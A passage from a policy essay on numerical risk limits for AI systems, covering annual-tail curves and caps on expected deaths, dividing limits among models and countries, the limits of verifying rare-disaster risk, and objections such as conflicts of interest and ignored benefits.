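The second part is an annual-tail limit drawn as a curve, like the criterion lines in section 6 but applied to the year's total. For most disasters it is looser than the single annual-tail limit in section 1, but it keeps getting stricter as the toll rises. It would rule out the system from section 1 that has a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing 400,000 people, because it allows a yearly chance of only 1 in 40,000 for such a toll.

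The curve allows 10 expected deaths a year from a system whose only danger is disasters of one size, compared with 25 from a system whose deaths happen separately. In effect, each death in a disaster counts 2.5 times. The extra weight is meant to cover side effects, such as overwhelmed hospitals, so the expected deaths should include only people the system kills directly. In section 7's example, the same injuries killed 3.7 times as many people when they all happened on one day, so a factor of 2.5 is at least plausible.

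The cap is still necessary alongside the curve, because a system that followed the curve exactly from 100 deaths to a million would have about 100 expected deaths a year.

The table applies the rule to the three systems from section 1 and to a hypothetical research agent that might help someone create a pathogen capable of killing all 8 billion people. It also shows what happens if the true probability or rate is ten times lower or higher than the estimate.

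| System, as estimated | True risk is a tenth of the estimate | Estimate is right | True risk is ten times the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady: about 20 separate deaths every year | Passes | Passes | Fails the cap and the curve |
| Faulty-update: 1-in-100 yearly chance of 2,000 deaths | Passes | Fails the curve, which allows 1 in 200 | Fails the cap and the curve |
| Rare-disaster: 1-in-500 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths | Passes | Fails the curve, which allows 1 in 1,000 | Fails the cap and the curve |
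| Research agent: 1-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction | Just passes | Fails only the limit on irreversible harm | Fails all three parts |

A tenfold error in one direction or the other changes the result for every system. An error in the death toll can matter just as much. If the dam disaster would kill 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the rare-disaster system exceeds the curve by a factor of 20 instead of 2. If the curve had a slope of 2 and the same limit at 10,000 deaths, the factor would be 200.

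A regulator could allow for this by banning a system only if its estimated risk is more than ten times the limit, and examining it closely if the estimate is between a tenth of the limit and ten times the limit. The regulator would then examine all four systems. This fits the survey, in which experts strongly supported further scrutiny of a system that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). But a company could keep using a system with nine times the permitted risk for years while the examination went on, so the regulator would need to set a deadline.

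The first two parts cover only deaths. To include economic damage, a regulator could convert it into deaths or set a separate limit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a conversion with six severity levels that equate certain numbers of deaths, dollars and lost jobs. Any such conversion is a value judgement, and the survey's experts preferred to keep different types of harm separate.

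### Dividing the limit among models, companies and countries

Suppose a country will accept 1,000 expected deaths a year from all AI systems. With 40 models in use, it could allow each one 25. If the number of models then grew to 400 and the limit per model stayed the same, the permitted total would rise to 10,000. If the country fixed the total instead, each model's share would fall to 2.5, and a model that kills 20 people a year would become illegal because other companies had released more models.

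Dividing the total by use would be fairer, and a company would gain nothing by splitting one model into two. With a billion users, the country could allow one expected death per million users a year. But it would have to lower that rate as use grew to keep the total from rising. The aviation limit is also a rate, so it allows more failures as flying increases. A fleet that always has 10,000 planes in the air could have a catastrophic failure about every 11 years, and a fleet twice the size could have one about every six.

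*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would scale safety requirements to a model's training compute, autonomy and reach, and recalculate them when its reach changes. That is better than ignoring the number of users, but the proposal measures reach relative to the most widely used model. If every model's users doubled, no model's score would change, even though twice as many people would be exposed.

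A limit on the extra risk from each release can also let the total grow. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the last one, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high, although each step looks small. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Koessler and colleagues add that a company might justify a reckless release by saying its competitors will be reckless too. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would prevent both problems.

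Expected deaths simply add up, so a regulator can divide them among companies without knowing whether their systems fail together. A regulator can't do this with the annual-tail curve. Section 5's ten medical assistants each have a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an update that kills 200 people. The curve allows a toll of 200 once in 20 years, so each assistant passes easily. But if all ten companies use the same underlying model and would receive a faulty version together, there is a 1-in-100 yearly chance of 2,000 deaths, twice what the curve allows.

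*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents at financial firms. It recommends one limit on what an agent can do in a single task and another on what the whole fleet can do, because agents that share a model can fail together even when each stays well within its own limit. This is another reason for the curve to cover every product that depends on a given model (section 9).

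A regulator can limit each source of risk within a system separately or set one limit for all of them combined. US space regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A rocket with a debris risk of 80 in a million and no other risk would have failed the old rule but would pass the new one. *CENTRY* (2026) instead divides an AI system's risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models. That might help engineers find a problem, but it is hard to say how much of a dosing error comes from the data and how much from the model trained on it.

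Dividing a limit among countries is hardest for disasters that cross borders. If 50 countries each allowed their companies a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a global pandemic, and the risks were independent, the world would face about one such pandemic every 200 years, even though each country could say its own limit was strict. Countries would need to agree on one worldwide limit for such disasters and then divide it.

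### What a regulator can count

The steady system is the easiest to check after release. A cap of 25 deaths a year allows about two a month. If the true rate were 200 a year, a regulator would see about 17 deaths in the first month, as long as hospitals could trace them to the system.

Smaller errors take longer to find. If a system causes 20 deaths in one year, the 95% upper bound on its yearly average is 29, above the cap of 25. The bound falls just below 25 after three years with 60 deaths. A regulator that required 95% confidence before release could therefore never approve such a new system, even though it meets the limit.

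Counting doesn't work for rare disasters because it takes too long. If a disaster has a yearly probability of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent years is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability is about 3/n. Showing that the rare-disaster system meets the curve's limit of 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The same formula gives section 1's figure of 30,000 years for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

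Running many copies of a system can quickly show that each copy's risk is low, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to check their combined risk. If 10,000 dams use the same software for three years without a disaster, they add up to 30,000 system-years, enough to show that each dam's yearly risk is no more than about 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, the 10,000 dams would have about one disaster a year between them, and the record for all the dams together is still only three years long. The copies also aren't fully independent. A bug triggered by a particular date could open the gates at every dam at once, and 30,000 system-years of operation before that date wouldn't reveal it.

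The regulator can still check parts of an estimate. Suppose engineers calculated the dam's 1-in-500 risk from three failures. The software wrongly orders the gates to open once every five years, an automatic lock fails to block the order one time in ten, and the operators then fail to step in one time in ten. Wrong orders happen often enough for the regulator to count them without waiting for a flood. If the software gives ten in five years instead of one, the estimate is probably about ten times too low.

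This makes near misses a good basis for enforcement. A fine after a disaster comes too late, and the company might be unable to pay it (section 4). A regulator could instead require the company to report every wrong order, and suspend the software if there are many more than the company predicted. The penalties would have to be large enough to discourage the company from hiding wrong orders. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine for a company that violates its own safety framework is $1 million, an eighth of the value of one life used in section 3.

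### How reliable are the substitutes for counting?

Laboratory tests can provide far more data than real accidents do. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority choose an acceptable failure rate and a range of situations, and that a statistical test then be used to check whether a system meets that rate. Directly showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, but the paper's method needs far fewer. It makes small random changes to an input, records the system's confidence in its top wrong answer, and fits a bell curve to estimate how often the system would choose that answer.

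On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, these estimates were within 1% of the exact figures. But the method depends on the bell curve fitting well, which it doesn't always do, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Like a limit on individual risk (section 1), a limit on failures per use doesn't cap total harm.

For misuse, researchers have to rely mostly on experts' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a given kind of malware if a certain coding task were the hardest its AI could do. Murray and colleagues used this method, but only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and those nine assessed only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the others, the researchers asked an AI model to play the part of five experts. On the attack that both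 assessed, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the risk could be more than ten times higher than the AI model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, which seems right.

Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000. This is reassuringly close, but the reviewers may have stayed near Righetti's numbers because they had seen them. The reviewers' 90% range, from 550 to 250,000, is as wide as Righetti's.

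Older industries have made worse mistakes in estimating risk. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate close to the engineers' estimate and more than 1,000 times management's.

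Levy and Perl offer commercial aviation as a better model, since no airliner crash has resulted from a failure of software certified under aviation's main software standard. That record excludes crashes caused by software that worked as designed, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after software responded to a faulty sensor. Similarly, an AI system could pass every test and still be dangerous because the tests left something out.

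Some AI companies have started to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has to state its assumptions, so outsiders can look for the weakest one. Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits AI, because engineers developed it for mature technologies and it can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

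The limit on irreversible harm depends most on this kind of argument. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance each year that somebody tries to use the research agent to cause extinction, and three safeguards would each fail to stop them one time in 1,000. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly risk is 1 in 10 billion, exactly the limit. But if just 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a weakness that all three share, the risk is about 1 in a million, 10,000 times the limit. Nobody could tell from the agent's record which case is true. Evaluators would do better to look for shared weaknesses than to argue about whether the risk is 1 in 10 billion.

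### Objections to numerical limits

Some people object that numerical limits give a false impression of precision because these estimates are so uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty, particularly when people use it to compare very different risks. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing ranges and the assumptions behind them. Even the lower end of a range as wide as 1,200 to 305,000 deaths is useful to know. A regulator that refuses to use numbers still has to choose how much risk to allow, since a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it estimates it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety research has produced many ways to argue that a system is safe without settling how safe it has to be.

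Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. The survey's experts strongly agreed that these could influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). Companies could do this without lying outright. If an estimate multiplies five numbers, reducing each by 37% makes the result ten times lower, and each reduction might look like a reasonable judgement.

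Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step, so that nobody can adjust the final answer. Outside assessors would also help, and the experts favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over the companies themselves (0.79). But Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often choose and pay their assessors, and may be able to stop them publishing bad results. Their remedies include shared funding, assessors assigned in rotation by a regulator, and a legal right to publish. These would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

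A third objection is that the limits ignore benefits. A medical assistant that kills 40 people a year and saves 1,000 would fail the cap of 25. A regulator could set higher limits for more useful systems, or count net harm (section 8). Maritime regulators have tried to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, using aviation's safety record and revenue. Revenue is a poor guide for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company that sold the model. It would be simpler to allow justified exceptions (section 5) to the cap and the curve, as long as they are public and temporary. The limit on irreversible harm should have no exceptions, because people who benefit today can't compensate everyone who would lose their future.

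Finally, a company might treat a limit of 25 deaths as permission to cause 25. It might stop making a system safer once estimated deaths fell to 24, or argue in court that the deaths were within the rules. To prevent this, the law could add a duty like Britain's to keep reducing risks (section 6), which the survey's experts supported for AI risks below the unacceptable level (0.90). The company would then still have to fix a known fault that kills one person a year if the fix was cheap. The law could also state that meeting the limit is no defence against a victim's lawsuit.
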